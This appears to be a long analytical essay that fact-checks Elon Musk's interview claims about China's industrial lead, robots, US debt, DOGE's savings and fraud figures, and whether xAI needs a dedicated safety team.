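Musk's example of work that Americans won't do was ore refining. "You just run out of humans," he said. But the American primary metals industry employs fewer than 400,000 people, about a quarter of 1% of the country's workers. Immigrants could easily double that workforce, as Mowshowitz suggests, if the government let them in. Immigration has instead fallen steeply, and Deseret News (2026) links America's slow population growth to that fall.

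### Hours and output

Musk is right that people in China work longer hours than Americans. Employees of Chinese companies averaged 48.3 hours a week in September 2026, according to Now財經's *【中國經濟】9月城鎮16至24歲失業率降至18%* (2026). Trading Economics gives 34.3 hours for the United States, a figure that includes many part-time workers.

They don't produce more each. The fairest comparison uses purchasing power parity, which applies one set of prices to both countries, so that a haircut counts the same in Texas and Sichuan. On that basis China's gross domestic product (GDP) was $41.2 trillion in 2025 and America's was $30.8 trillion, according to the World Bank data in DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead*. China had 725 million workers and the United States about 163 million, so the output per worker was

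- China: $41.2 trillion ÷ 725 million = about $57,000
- United States: $30.8 trillion ÷ 163 million = about $189,000

The average American worker therefore produces 3.3 times as much in a year as the average Chinese worker. If everyone worked the weekly hours above all year, output per hour would be about $23 in China and $106 in America, a ratio of 4.7. The hourly figures are rough because the Chinese average leaves out farmers, but no plausible correction would put China ahead.

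Musk may be thinking of the best Chinese factories, including Tesla's in Shanghai, one of the company's most productive. But he applied his guess about productivity to the whole country, and it is far off for the national average, which also covers millions of people on small farms.

At the Davos meeting in January 2026, Musk said that a robot economy's output is average productivity per robot times the number of robots, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. The same formula works for people. China has 4.5 times as many workers as America, and each produces about 30% as much, so China's output is about 1.3 times America's, which means America produces about three-quarters as much as China rather than a quarter.

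### Three times the electricity

China generated 10,575 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). That was 2.4 times the 4,425 generated by the United States, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). Nineteen days before the interview came out, China's energy agency had claimed only that the country used more than twice as much electricity as America, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026).

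The ratio has hardly moved since. The American forecast for 2026 is 4,539 terawatt-hours. To generate three times that, China would need about 13,600, which is 29% more than it generated in 2025. Its electricity use grew by only 3.7% from January to October, according to the energy agency's release, 国家能源局's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *国家统计局：10月份规上工业发电量7940亿千瓦时 同比下降2.1%* (2026) reported that generation by the larger producers grew by 1.8%. Either rate would leave the ratio at about 2.4 for the year. Even if China grew by 5% a year and America by 2%, the ratio would not reach three until about 2034.

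American electricity output barely changed from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s, but it set a record in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, and should set another in 2026.

Musk is right that China's electricity supply is growing faster than America's. Fortune reported that he said at Davos, "China's growth in electricity is tremendous." China added about 480 terawatt-hours in 2025, four times what America added. Thermal plants, mostly coal, supplied 60% of China's electricity that year and solar supplied 11%, so Fortune was wrong to write that China relies primarily on solar power. But solar did provide about two-thirds of the growth.

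Musk's figure would have been too low if he had been talking about industry. Chinese industry used 5,637 terawatt-hours of electricity in the first ten months of 2026, or nearly 6,800 at a yearly rate. American industry bought 1,047 in the year to June, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026). The ratio is 6.5, but the true one is somewhat lower because the Chinese figure includes what power plants use themselves and the American one leaves out electricity that factories generate on site.

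### How the ranking changes

China's lead shrinks and then disappears as the measure widens from factories to the whole economy. Manufacturing value added in the table is the value of factories' output minus the cost of the materials and services they buy. Those figures are approximate and for 2024.

| Measure | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by industry, 2026 yearly rate (US: year to June) | 6,800 TWh | 1,047 TWh | 6.5 |
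| Electricity generated, 2025 | 10,575 TWh | 4,425 TWh | 2.4 |
| Manufacturing value added, 2024 | $4.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | 1.6 |
| GDP at purchasing power parity, 2025 | $41.2 trillion | $30.8 trillion | 1.3 |
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2025 | $19.6 trillion | $30.8 trillion | 0.6 |

Measuring by electricity exaggerates China's lead because heavy industry uses so much of it. Industry uses 63% of China's electricity, compared with about a quarter of America's. China made 45 million tons of aluminum in 2025. At about 13,500 kilowatt-hours a ton, that took around 600 terawatt-hours, equal to nearly 14% of America's total generation. Designing chips or writing software adds far more to GDP per kilowatt-hour than smelting aluminum does.

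Electricity use also depends on the weather, so changes in it can be poor evidence about the economy. Chinese households used 6.4% less in October 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because October 2025 had been unusually hot and people had run their air conditioners.

The two GDP figures differ because prices are lower in China. A dollar bought 7.14 yuan on average in 2025, but the World Bank's comparison implies that 3.4 yuan bought as much in China as a dollar did in America. GDP at market rates is the better guide to what a country can buy abroad, such as lithography machines or foreign chips, while GDP at purchasing power is better for judging how much it produces and how many engineers it can afford at home. The ranking at market rates isn't about to change. Коваленко's *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP* reports that the International Monetary Fund forecasts a 2026 GDP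 of $31.8 trillion for America and $20.7 trillion for China.

Electricity is therefore a poor proxy for the size of the economy, and Mowshowitz is right to complain. Musk also called it a rough guide to industrial capacity, which is easier to defend. The objection about hardware doesn't apply to that claim, because Musk was trying to measure hardware.

### Metals, magnets and power plants

A country that wants robots or power stations quickly needs refined metal, motors, transformers and people who know how to make them. Hospitals and law firms also count towards GDP, but they can't be turned into factories. China has far more of the necessary materials, equipment and skilled people than America does. In 2025 it made 773,000 industrial robots, 28% more than the year before, and its output of power generation equipment rose 38% to 371 gigawatts.

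China's total generating capacity grew by about 540 gigawatts in the same year. The United States expects to add 92 gigawatts of solar and wind in 2026 and 2027 together. Capacity overstates the difference, because much of what China added is solar, and its actual generation rose by less than 5%. But if a country can install equipment that fast, its data centers are less likely to have to wait for power.

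Musk's claim about refining is roughly right for the minerals that matter most to electronics and batteries. The International Energy Agency found in 2025 that China was the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of around 70%, more than twice the rest of the world's. He overstates China's share of bulk metals, since it makes about 60% of the world's aluminum and about half of its refined copper.

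He also said that China refines 98% of the world's gallium. That is about right, but the reason is that China has an enormous aluminum industry and sells gallium cheaply, not that America lacks workers. Gallium is a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminum, and the world uses less than a thousand tons a year. A robot could help build an American plant, but it would still have to compete with Chinese prices.

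Rare earths are a better example. Musk described American companies mining the ore and shipping it to China, where companies refine it, make it into magnets, build those into motor parts and send them back. This gives China leverage over anyone who makes motors, and China has used it. In April 2025 Musk told investors that Chinese export controls on magnets were affecting Optimus.

But America and its allies have similar leverage over China. Collison mentioned advanced chips and turbine engines, which China struggles to make without foreign technology, and Musk agreed that China is behind in a few areas. AI depends on advanced chips more than on any other part of the supply chain. China's industrial base makes it a strong favorite in cars, solar panels and probably cheap robots, but "utterly dominate" is too strong for AI while China can't make or freely buy the best chips.

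### Whether robots can build the base they need

Patel saw a problem with using robots to catch up, because if building humanoids depends on manufacturing workers, China will build more of them and reach the robot economy first. "Well, we'll see. Maybe," Musk replied. Patel added that making a million Optimus robots requires the manufacturing that the robots are supposed to provide. Musk said Tesla could close that loop "pretty quickly" by using a small number of robots to help build the next ones.

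To match China's labor, America would need about 175 million robots, each as capable as a person and working nonstop, 168 hours a week. Using the average hours above, China's workers put in about 35 billion hours a week and America's about 5.6 billion. At a million robots a year, the rate Musk plans for the current Optimus, closing that gap would take 175 years. He told Patel that a country making hundreds of millions a year would be "the most competitive country by far", and at that rate closing the gap would take a year or less. America wouldn't need to match every Chinese hour, since its workers already produce much more per hour, but Tesla is still far from making even a million robots a year.

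China can also use robots to build robots. If it starts with ten times America's output and doubles that every year, America would have to multiply its own output by about 3.2 every year to catch up in five years. Starting the same process later isn't enough, so Musk needs Optimus to be much better than its Chinese rivals, as he says it will be.

Patel's problem isn't fully circular, however, because the first million robots need only a small part of an industrial base. If each robot contained three kilograms of rare-earth magnets, making a million a year would take 3,000 tons. MP Materials, a Pentagon-backed American mining company, plans to expand its magnet capacity to 10,000 tons a year, with a new plant due to start up in 2028. Tesla has also built a lithium refinery in Corpus Christi and a nickel refinery in Austin, which Musk described proudly in the interview.

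Human workers built those refineries and are expanding the magnet supply. America can therefore make the parts for its first robots without already having robots, which answers Patel. This also weakens Musk's claim that America needs Optimus to build refineries. MP Materials expanded because the government provided money and guaranteed a price for rare earths, and similar policies could pay for other refineries while Tesla is still working on the robot's hands.

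## The national debt, DOGE and the danger from government

Musk also expects robots to rescue the United States from its debts. Patel asked what the point of DOGE's cuts had been if, as Musk predicted, the economy would reach double-digit growth within a few years. Musk said that interest payments already exceed the military budget and that America is "1000% going to go bankrupt" without AI and robots. He had hoped that cutting waste and fraud would delay bankruptcy long enough to build the AI and robots.

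Mowshowitz writes that Musk then repeated "various disingenuous talking points that I won't go into". He doesn't identify them, and some of Musk's figures are right.

### Whether America is going bankrupt

Musk is right that the government spends more on interest than on defense. It paid $1.05 trillion in net interest in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, or about $2.9 billion a day (Ma, 2026, *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, had expected defense to cost $885 billion that year (*By the Numbers*, 2026), a little below the trillion dollars Musk gave for the military budget. CBO forecasts that interest will be almost double defense spending by 2036 (House Budget Committee, 2026).

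The debt is also growing faster than the economy. CBO (2026) expects the debt held by the public, which leaves out what the government owes its own trust funds, to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036. The previous record was 106%, just after the Second World War. Auerbach and Gale (2026), in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, report CBO's projection of 175% for 2056 and calculate that it would be 211% if Congress extended temporary tax cuts and kept up government services.

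These forecasts may be too optimistic. CBO assumed the government would pay about 4.1% on ten-year bonds in 2026, but by October investors were demanding more than 5%. Over $10 trillion of the debt falls due within a year, and the government has to borrow that money again at current rates. Each extra percentage point on $10 trillion adds $100 billion a year in interest.

Even so, "bankrupt" is the wrong word, because the government owes dollars and can create more of them. Musk himself complained that it "just prints more money". The danger is that investors lose confidence and demand much higher interest, or that the central bank creates so much money to cover the debt that prices soar. Maya MacGuineas, who runs the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, warns that "the whole thing could come crashing down". But nobody knows how much debt would cause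 that. On a broader measure of debt, Japan's government has owed more than twice the country's GDP for over a decade without defaulting.

Musk has a better case that AI could solve the problem. If d is the debt as a share of GDP, g is the growth rate of the economy including inflation, and f is the year's deficit as a share of GDP, then

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ / (1 + g) + f

The table starts with debt at 100% of GDP and uses a deficit of 6% of GDP every year. It adds 2% inflation to the growth rates that Musk and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hope for.

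| Growth, including inflation | Whose figure | Debt after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | CBO's forecast | 119% of GDP |
| 5% | Bessent's hope of 3% real growth | 110% |
| 12% | Musk's double-digit growth, taken as 10% | 70% |

If the economy grew as fast as Musk predicts, the debt burden would shrink without any cuts. Higher tax revenue would probably shrink it even faster, unless interest rates also rose a lot.

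Economists who have studied the question, including Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026) for the Brookings Institution, don't expect AI to do nearly so much. According to Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, higher productivity could reduce deficits by $2.2 trillion, but longer lives, a shrinking workforce or an AI arms race could offset some of the savings. The government is on course to borrow about $24 trillion between 2026 and 2036. Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-sparked economic miracle will not save the federal budget*, doubts that AI will produce the trillions in annual savings that would spare Congress hard decisions. Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, writes that even the optimists aren't forecasting enough growth. Musk does forecast enough, but his forecast relies on timelines of the kind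 he usually misses.

He is wrong that "nothing else" can solve the problem. If the economy grows at the 3.9% a year CBO projects, cutting the deficit to about 3.75% of GDP would hold the debt at 100% of GDP. That would take tax increases or spending cuts of roughly $700 billion a year, and more later as the population ages. It would be painful, but Congress and the president have recently made changes on a similar scale. CBO estimated in February that the 2025 tax and spending act would add $4.7 trillion to deficits over ten years, and that higher tariffs, at the rates then in force, would reduce them by $3 trillion.

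CBO director Phillip Swagel said it was "probably not plausible" that a strong economy alone could stabilize the debt (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). He thought that would take growth of 5–6%. Otherwise the country has to change its taxes and spending, which he called "inherently political choices". The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026) makes the more moderate point that strong growth will have to be part of the solution.

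### Half a trillion dollars of fraud

Musk told Patel that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had put fraud at roughly half a trillion dollars a year during the Biden administration. GAO's *Fraud Risk Management*, published in April 2024, estimates annual losses of $233 billion to $521 billion, and Musk quoted the top of that range.

GAO based the range on data from 2018 to 2022, so it includes the pandemic, when agencies rushed out unemployment benefits and business loans with few checks. The high end is therefore a poor guide to an ordinary year. Gorman calculates in *New GAO Report Provides First-Ever Estimate of Government-Wide Fraud* that the range equals 3–7% of spending. According to ASIS's *GAO Estimates U.S. Government Loses Upwards of $500 Billion Each Year*, the estimate excludes tax fraud and any state-level fraud that federal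 authorities didn't report.

Patel answered that an inspector general had found about $70 billion of Social Security fraud over seven years, or $10 billion a year, and asked where the other $490 billion was. But he was comparing one program with the whole government, and his number was for improper payments, not fraud. In 2024 the Social Security Administration's inspector general reported nearly $72 billion of improper payments over the eight fiscal years from 2015 to 2022, which was 0.84% of the benefits paid.

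An improper payment is one the agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. If a disabled woman goes back to work and reports it, but the agency takes six months to update her file, the extra benefits are improper, but nobody has committed fraud. A man who hides his job to keep his benefits has committed fraud. The inspector general's total includes both, so the fraud Social Security detected must be lower than that. The total wouldn't include fraud that nobody noticed.

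Musk's most striking example was his claim that Social Security's records had "20 million people marked as alive" who were over 115. In 2023 the inspector general did find 18.9 million people in the records who were born in 1920 or earlier and had no recorded death. That is close to Musk's figure, but the age cutoff is about 102, not 115. Most of these people died before the agency kept electronic records.

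Only about 44,000 of the 18.9 million received benefits, because the database lists everyone who has ever had a Social Security number. That is fewer than the number of living Americans over 100, so many of those payments may have been correct. Since 2015 the agency has also automatically stopped paying anyone whose recorded age reaches 115.

Musk fell back on the argument that other agencies check the same database to see whether somebody is alive, so a thief could use a dead person's number to claim a loan or another benefit. That is a sensible reason to correct the records, and the inspector general had also warned about misuse. But when Patel asked how much money this fraud cost, Musk gave GAO's figure for all kinds of fraud.

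### Why 90% efficiency isn't a measurement

When Patel kept asking about the half-trillion-dollar figure, Musk estimated waste and fraud a different way. He said that nobody believes the government has no fraud, and that calling it 90% efficient would be generous. Since it spends $7.5 trillion a year, he concluded that at least $750 billion must be waste and fraud.

Musk's $750 billion estimate depends entirely on his starting figure of 90%. Starting with 97% would have given him $225 billion, and nothing in his argument favors one percentage over the other. He also switched from discussing fraud to discussing "waste and fraud". An unnecessary office building wastes money even if everyone involved is honest, and preventing that waste requires a different decision from detecting fraud.

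A fraud rate of 10% looks too high given what is known about particular programs. About $1 trillion of the spending is interest, which goes to people who lent the government money. Social Security costs more than $1.6 trillion, with an improper payment rate below 1%. For fraud to reach $750 billion, around 15% of everything else, including soldiers' pay, would have to be fraudulent, which is twice the top of GAO's range.

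Musk's comparison with PayPal was better. He said it took great competence to reduce fraud there to 1% of payments, so a careless government must lose "much more than 1%". Even the low end of GAO's range is about 3%, so he is probably right. Collison, who knows the subject from Stripe, pointed out that the government faces a much wider variety of fraud than a payments company. That makes the comparison less exact, but also gives a reason to expect the government to lose more.

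### What DOGE saved

Musk originally suggested that DOGE could save $2 trillion, according to Columbia Gorge News. DOGE shut down on 4 July 2026, claiming $215 billion in savings. About $110 billion of that came from canceled contracts, grants and leases, which it listed on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. The rest came from asset sales, staff cuts and changes to regulations.

GAO audited the $110 billion in August 2026. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) reports that DOGE didn't follow its own stated method for most of the contract savings, and gave too little information to verify the method behind 96% of the grant savings. In one entry, DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a contract for computer services at military hospitals and clinics, but the Pentagon never canceled or reduced the contract. DOGE also reported $113 million in savings from leases, but the savings it listed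 added up to $53.5 million. The government was already ending 108 of the 264 leases when DOGE began. DOGE didn't answer GAO's questions.

GAO found no action to terminate 2,503 of the contracts from which DOGE claimed savings, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters & Blumenthal Release GAO Report Finding DOGE Misled Americans*. Those contracts account for $27.4 billion, or 45%, of its claimed contract savings. The press release comes from the Democrats who requested the audit.

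The lowest count came from Politico, which in August 2025 put DOGE's contract savings so far at about $1.4 billion, compared with the $52.8 billion DOGE had claimed, according to Gizmodo. Much of the difference comes from counting the most an agency could have spent. Suppose a contract lets an agency order up to $100 million of consulting, and the agency has ordered $30 million and expects to order $10 million more. Canceling the contract saves $10 million, but subtracting past orders from the limit gives $70 million. Even the $10 million doesn't reduce the deficit if the agency spends it on something else.

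Politico's count excludes grants and staff, so DOGE's savings were higher. The federal workforce shrank by more than 200,000 people in 2025. If each had cost $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, the government would save about $30 billion a year. But it paid many people to leave, and Fortune noted that agencies had to rehire some critical employees. Total federal spending still rose 6% in fiscal 2026.

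DOGE also made agencies attach a code to each Treasury payment showing which budget it came from. Musk told Patel this would probably save $100–200 billion a year. The codes should help auditors, but they save money only when someone uses them to stop a bad payment, and Musk didn't say how often that had happened.

### PEPFAR

Mowshowitz complains that Musk never mentioned "feeding PEPFAR into a wood chipper". Neither Patel nor Collison asked about it. PEPFAR is the American program against HIV. George W. Bush started it in 2003, and the US government credits it with saving more than 25 million lives. The wood chipper phrase adapts Musk's boast in February 2025 of feeding USAID, the American aid agency that ran much of PEPFAR's work, into the wood chipper.

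President Trump ordered the freeze on foreign aid in January 2025, and DOGE then helped dismantle USAID. The State Department exempted life-saving HIV treatment from the freeze, but clinics closed and lost staff because payments stopped, and many prevention services ended. In July 2025 UNAIDS, the United Nations program on HIV, estimated that a permanent end to American support would cause about 4 million extra AIDS deaths and 6 million extra infections by 2029.

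That estimate is for a complete collapse, which did not happen. Congress dropped a proposed $400 million cut to PEPFAR that same month, and the State Department later promised to keep paying for HIV drugs. The true toll should be much lower than 4 million, though partial cuts can also kill many people. A study in *The Lancet*, also based on modeling, projected 14 million extra deaths by 2030 from the cuts to all of USAID's work, including malaria and child nutrition. Musk wrote in March 2025 that nobody had died because of the pause, which is very hard to believe of a program that supplied daily medicine to about 20 million people.

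### How much time the cuts bought

Mowshowitz says the interviewers' question about why DOGE matters if AI is coming "goes unanswered", apart from Musk's claim that the country would be in trouble without AI. That is unfair to Musk, who says clearly in the transcript that he wanted to delay a debt crisis until AI could pay for everything. His answer is logical, so whether it justifies DOGE depends on how long a delay DOGE achieved.

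CBO expected the debt to rise by about 1.5 percentage points of GDP between 2026 and 2027. Dividing each saving by that rise shows roughly how long it would delay the rise in debt. For the $2 trillion saving, the table uses CBO's projections beyond 2027.

| One-time saving | Source of the figure | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 billion | Politico's count of contract savings | 1 day |
| $110 billion | DOGE's claim for contracts, grants and leases | Under 3 months |
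| $215 billion | DOGE's claim for everything | 5 months |
| $2 trillion | Musk's original suggestion | More than 3 years |

Savings that recur every year are worth more. If DOGE had really saved $215 billion annually, the debt would reach about 115% of GDP in 2036 instead of 120%, delaying its growth by two or three years. But DOGE's total includes asset sales and contracts that would have ended anyway. The $30 billion a year saved on staff would delay the debt's growth by about three weeks each year, and abolishing PEPFAR completely, at around $6 billion a year, would delay it by five days.

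Musk's own forecasts also make the delay seem unnecessary. If AI brings double-digit growth within a few years, that growth will arrive while the debt is still near its 1946 record, and probably before any crisis. If AI takes 20 years, a delay of five months won't help. DOGE's savings would have mattered only if a crisis had been due shortly before AI and robots could produce that growth. Musk could reply that lenders can lose confidence without warning, and that visible cuts reassure them. But at about the same time, the government was passing legislation that added $4.7 trillion to its deficits, which Musk opposed but failed to stop.

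Mowshowitz thinks Musk should never have used his political capital on a "fraud" hunt, because it was unlikely to change much even if AI never arrived. He is right about DOGE but too dismissive of fraud. Eliminating all the fraud GAO estimates would save between a third and three-quarters of the $700 billion a year needed to stabilize the debt. Nobody could catch all of it, but catching even a quarter would save more than most budget reforms.

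Musk told Patel that most fraud is in Medicare, Medicaid, Social Security and disability benefits, but DOGE mostly looked elsewhere. Its Wall of Receipts lists contracts, grants and leases, most of them legal spending that the administration didn't want. Trump also fired many of the inspectors general, whose job is to find fraud.

Patel asked why Musk hadn't gone after the tariffs and permits that slow down AI and robots. "I'm not the president," Musk replied. That was a fair point, but it applied to spending cuts too. If nothing but AI could save the country, persuading Trump to exempt solar panels from tariffs might have done more than anything DOGE tried.

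Mowshowitz would like Musk to admit that DOGE was at best a poor use of his influence. Musk came closer to admitting this than the post suggests. He told Patel "Perhaps I should have known better", though he meant that he had underestimated how hard it is to cut fraud. Two months earlier, on *The Katie Miller Podcast*, he had said he wouldn't do it again, according to The Singju Post. He didn't admit to harming anyone. In the interview he called the people who objected fraudsters who invent stories about dying baby pandas, and he didn't mention people with honest complaints, such as patients whose clinics had closed.

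### Government as the biggest danger

Later, Patel asked whether Grok should be able to refuse a military order. Musk answered that "maybe the biggest danger of AI and robotics going wrong is government". He called government the biggest corporation, with a monopoly on violence, and said it could use AI and robots to suppress the population. He thinks the solution is to limit government's powers, as the US Constitution intends.

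Governments using AI and robots to control their citizens is a real danger. A dictator today needs soldiers and police who will obey, and regimes have fallen when those forces refused to fire on crowds. Robots that follow every order would remove that protection, and AI could read every citizen's messages at little cost. The case for Musk's claim that corporations "have better morality than the government" is much weaker. He gave no evidence for it, and Tesla's customers can't remove him the way voters can remove a government.

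Mowshowitz objects that this fear "does not make sense in the same world" as Musk's belief that AI will take control from humans, because then no government would control the AI either.

The two beliefs can both be true if they concern different periods. Musk told Collison he could describe the endpoint, in which AI far exceeds human intelligence, but that "what happens is very difficult to predict" along the way. Until then, governments would still control the robots and could do terrible things with them. A government might also decide what values the AI has when it takes over, so the transition could affect what happens afterward.

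That reply removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why government would be the *biggest* danger. A government that oppresses people for ten years does less harm than an AI that kills them or rules them badly forever. Musk's ranking makes sense if he is fairly confident that AI will turn out well unless a government corrupts it, but his argument that an AI would find humans interesting is a poor basis for that confidence. His remedy would also work only during the transition, since a constitution can't restrain a machine that nobody controls.

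### What limits Musk would set

Patel then asked what Musk's own companies would do about it, and suggested a written policy forbidding governments to use Optimus for certain purposes, or a rule in the moral constitution that Musk had said Grok should have. Musk replied that it is hard not to obey a law that politicians have passed and can enforce, and he returned to limited government and the separation of powers.

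He is right that a company can't ignore a law. But governments usually get technology by buying it, and a seller can refuse or attach conditions. xAI was free to turn down the Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that it won in July 2025. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. Companies can therefore set their own limits, though these may not last.

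Patel suggested that Musk would eventually have to set the limits himself, because the government already depends on SpaceX and would come to depend on his robots and satellites too. "You think I'll be the boss of the government?" Musk asked. When Patel proposed a policy that Musk's companies would never help to suppress classical liberalism, Musk named no use he would refuse and promised only to do his best to ensure that anything in his control "maximizes the good outcome for humanity".

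Musk has refused a government before. In 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on Starlink near Crimea so that Ukrainian sea drones could attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Musk declined and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Whether or not he was right, he made the decision himself during the war, and Ukraine had no published rule to consult beforehand.

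## Whether xAI needs a safety team

Musk also relies on his own and his engineers' judgment to keep his AI safe. In mid-February 2026, after reports that xAI no longer had safety staff, he wrote on X that at xAI "everyone's job is safety". He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams either, yet make the safest car and rocket. In a postscript titled "Safety Third at xAI", which opens with the words "Or never", Mowshowitz suggests that xAI may not prioritize safety at all.

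### Who left, and who said what

Safety staff were the first to leave, and three of them announced their departures in early December 2025. *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, by Gold, names them as Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, Norman Mu, who led safety work on training and reasoning, and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality. Mu wrote in his farewell that his team had produced xAI's first risk framework and its first model cards, the reports that describe a model's safety tests. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that the safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

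Two cofounders then left xAI, on 9 and 10 February 2026. Tony Wu had led the reasoning team and Jimmy Ba had led research and safety (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). Musk said that xAI had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution" (The Decoder, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*). On 13 February, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026, The Verge) quoted two former employees who described a company with almost no safety work. Mowshowitz posted some of the quotations on X without comment, and Musk replied to him.

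Most of the damaging claims come from people who would not give their names.

| Claim | Who made it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three senior safety staff left in December 2025 | The three themselves, publicly | CNN and the Washington Post both reported it |
| The safety team had two or three people | Two people who spoke to the Washington Post | CNN also called the team small |
| "Safety is a dead org at xAI" | One unnamed former employee | Musk's new organization chart showed no safety team |
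| There is "zero safety whatsoever" | A second unnamed former employee | xAI's model cards report safety tests, so this can't be literally true |
| Engineers put changes straight into the product, for a long time with no human review | The same second person | None published, but Musk didn't deny it |
| Musk was angry about limits on Grok's image generator | One unnamed source who spoke to CNN | Musk publicly promoted Grok's "spicy mode" |

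The Verge's two sources broadly agree, but the second left before the February reorganization and couldn't have seen what it changed. Both may also resent their old employer. Mowshowitz repeats their claims with little caution and calls the outlook for safety at xAI "maximally bad". His stronger point is that Musk's reply addressed the missing department but not the account of engineers releasing their work without review.

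### Mowshowitz's rebuttal

Mowshowitz agrees that everyone should be responsible for safety, but says that this "doesn't get you out of having a dedicated team". He makes the same point about security, recruiting and controlling costs. Every employee should avoid wasting money, for instance, but a company still needs accountants. He expects Musk to announce that safety is everyone's job "and then not make anyone's job safety."

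Musk contrasted his approach with "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". Mowshowitz asks whether xAI's own safety department had been fake. If so, xAI had been using it to reassure people falsely, and if it did real work, losing its leaders was serious. Musk could reply that he meant departments at other AI companies, but he would still have to explain who took over the work Mu described.

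### Who looks after safety at Tesla and SpaceX

Mowshowitz calls Musk's statements about Tesla and SpaceX "straightforwardly false". He says Tesla has an Environmental, Health and Safety team, and SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance.

Mowshowitz's Tesla example disproves Musk's literal claim but doesn't address the safety of the car, which is what Musk was talking about. The kind of team Mowshowitz cites mainly protects factory workers and the environment. A better example is Tesla's crash laboratory, where specialists test cars and study data from real accidents to improve the design. Safety is their main job, though they may not call themselves a safety department.

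SpaceX is an even worse example for Musk. Federal rules require rocket launch companies to appoint a safety official who can examine any part of the operation and has direct access to the person running the mission. SpaceX also hired William Gerstenmaier, who had run NASA's human spaceflight program, and put him in charge of build and flight reliability.

Musk is right that NASA trusts Dragon, the SpaceX capsule that carries its astronauts. After two astronauts flew to the Space Station on Boeing's Starliner in 2024, NASA sent the Starliner back empty and brought them home on a Dragon. But SpaceX earned that trust under close supervision. NASA set Dragon's safety requirements and reviewed its design and tests for years, and NASA's safety office still takes part in the review before each NASA crewed flight. If Grok had to pass a comparable review before every release, xAI's lack of a safety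 team would matter much less.

SpaceX's record on worker safety is less impressive. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries there, including amputations and one death, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Some employees blamed a lax safety culture and Musk's sense of urgency about space. SpaceX has defended its record and says it trains its workers extensively.

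### Whether Tesla makes the safest car

Mowshowitz checked Musk's other claim by asking four chatbots which car is safest. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok chose Mazda, and Claude chose Volvo. This is weak evidence because the chatbots learned from many of the same articles, so the three matching answers aren't independent. Also, none of the four chatbots defined "safest".

Crash tests measure how well a car protects people in a particular collision, and Tesla does extremely well in them. Its main models have earned five stars from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator. In 2022 the Model Y got the highest overall score that Euro NCAP, the European testing program, had given under its rules at the time. Mazda and Volvo also do very well. Most of the cars Mazda sells in the United States regularly win the top award from the Insurance Institute for Highway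 Safety, a research group that insurers fund.

Tesla has overstated such results before. In 2018 it claimed that the Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car NHTSA had tested. NHTSA told Musk the claim was misleading because its frontal crash results are comparable only between cars of similar weight. When a heavy car and a light one collide, the people in the light one are in more danger, even if both cars do well in a test against a wall.

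Death rates, however, don't support Musk's claim. In 2024 the car-sales website iSeeCars estimated that recent Teslas had 5.6 fatal crashes per billion miles, the highest rate of any brand and twice the average of 2.8. The rate also depends on how people drive, and Teslas accelerate very fast. Tesla objected that iSeeCars had underestimated how far its cars travel. If the true mileage were twice as high, Tesla's rate would be average, so the estimate doesn't show that Teslas are especially dangerous.

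Tesla's driver assistance software is closer to what xAI makes, and regulators have criticized it much more than the car's structure. In 2024 NHTSA finished a three-year investigation of Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers misused the system in ways Tesla could have foreseen, and concluded that Tesla did too little to keep drivers paying attention.

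Tesla's cars are very safe by some measures, but no good evidence shows that they are the safest. Mowshowitz's verdict that Tesla is "clearly not the best" is also too strong, given its crash-test scores.

### The case for making safety everyone's job

Musk's complaint about fake departments has a respectable precedent. The presidential commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the space shuttle Challenger titled a chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". The commission was surprised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff during many hours of testimony. NASA had safety staff, but they took no part in the decisions that led to the launch.

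Musk could also point to more recent examples from AI companies. In 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

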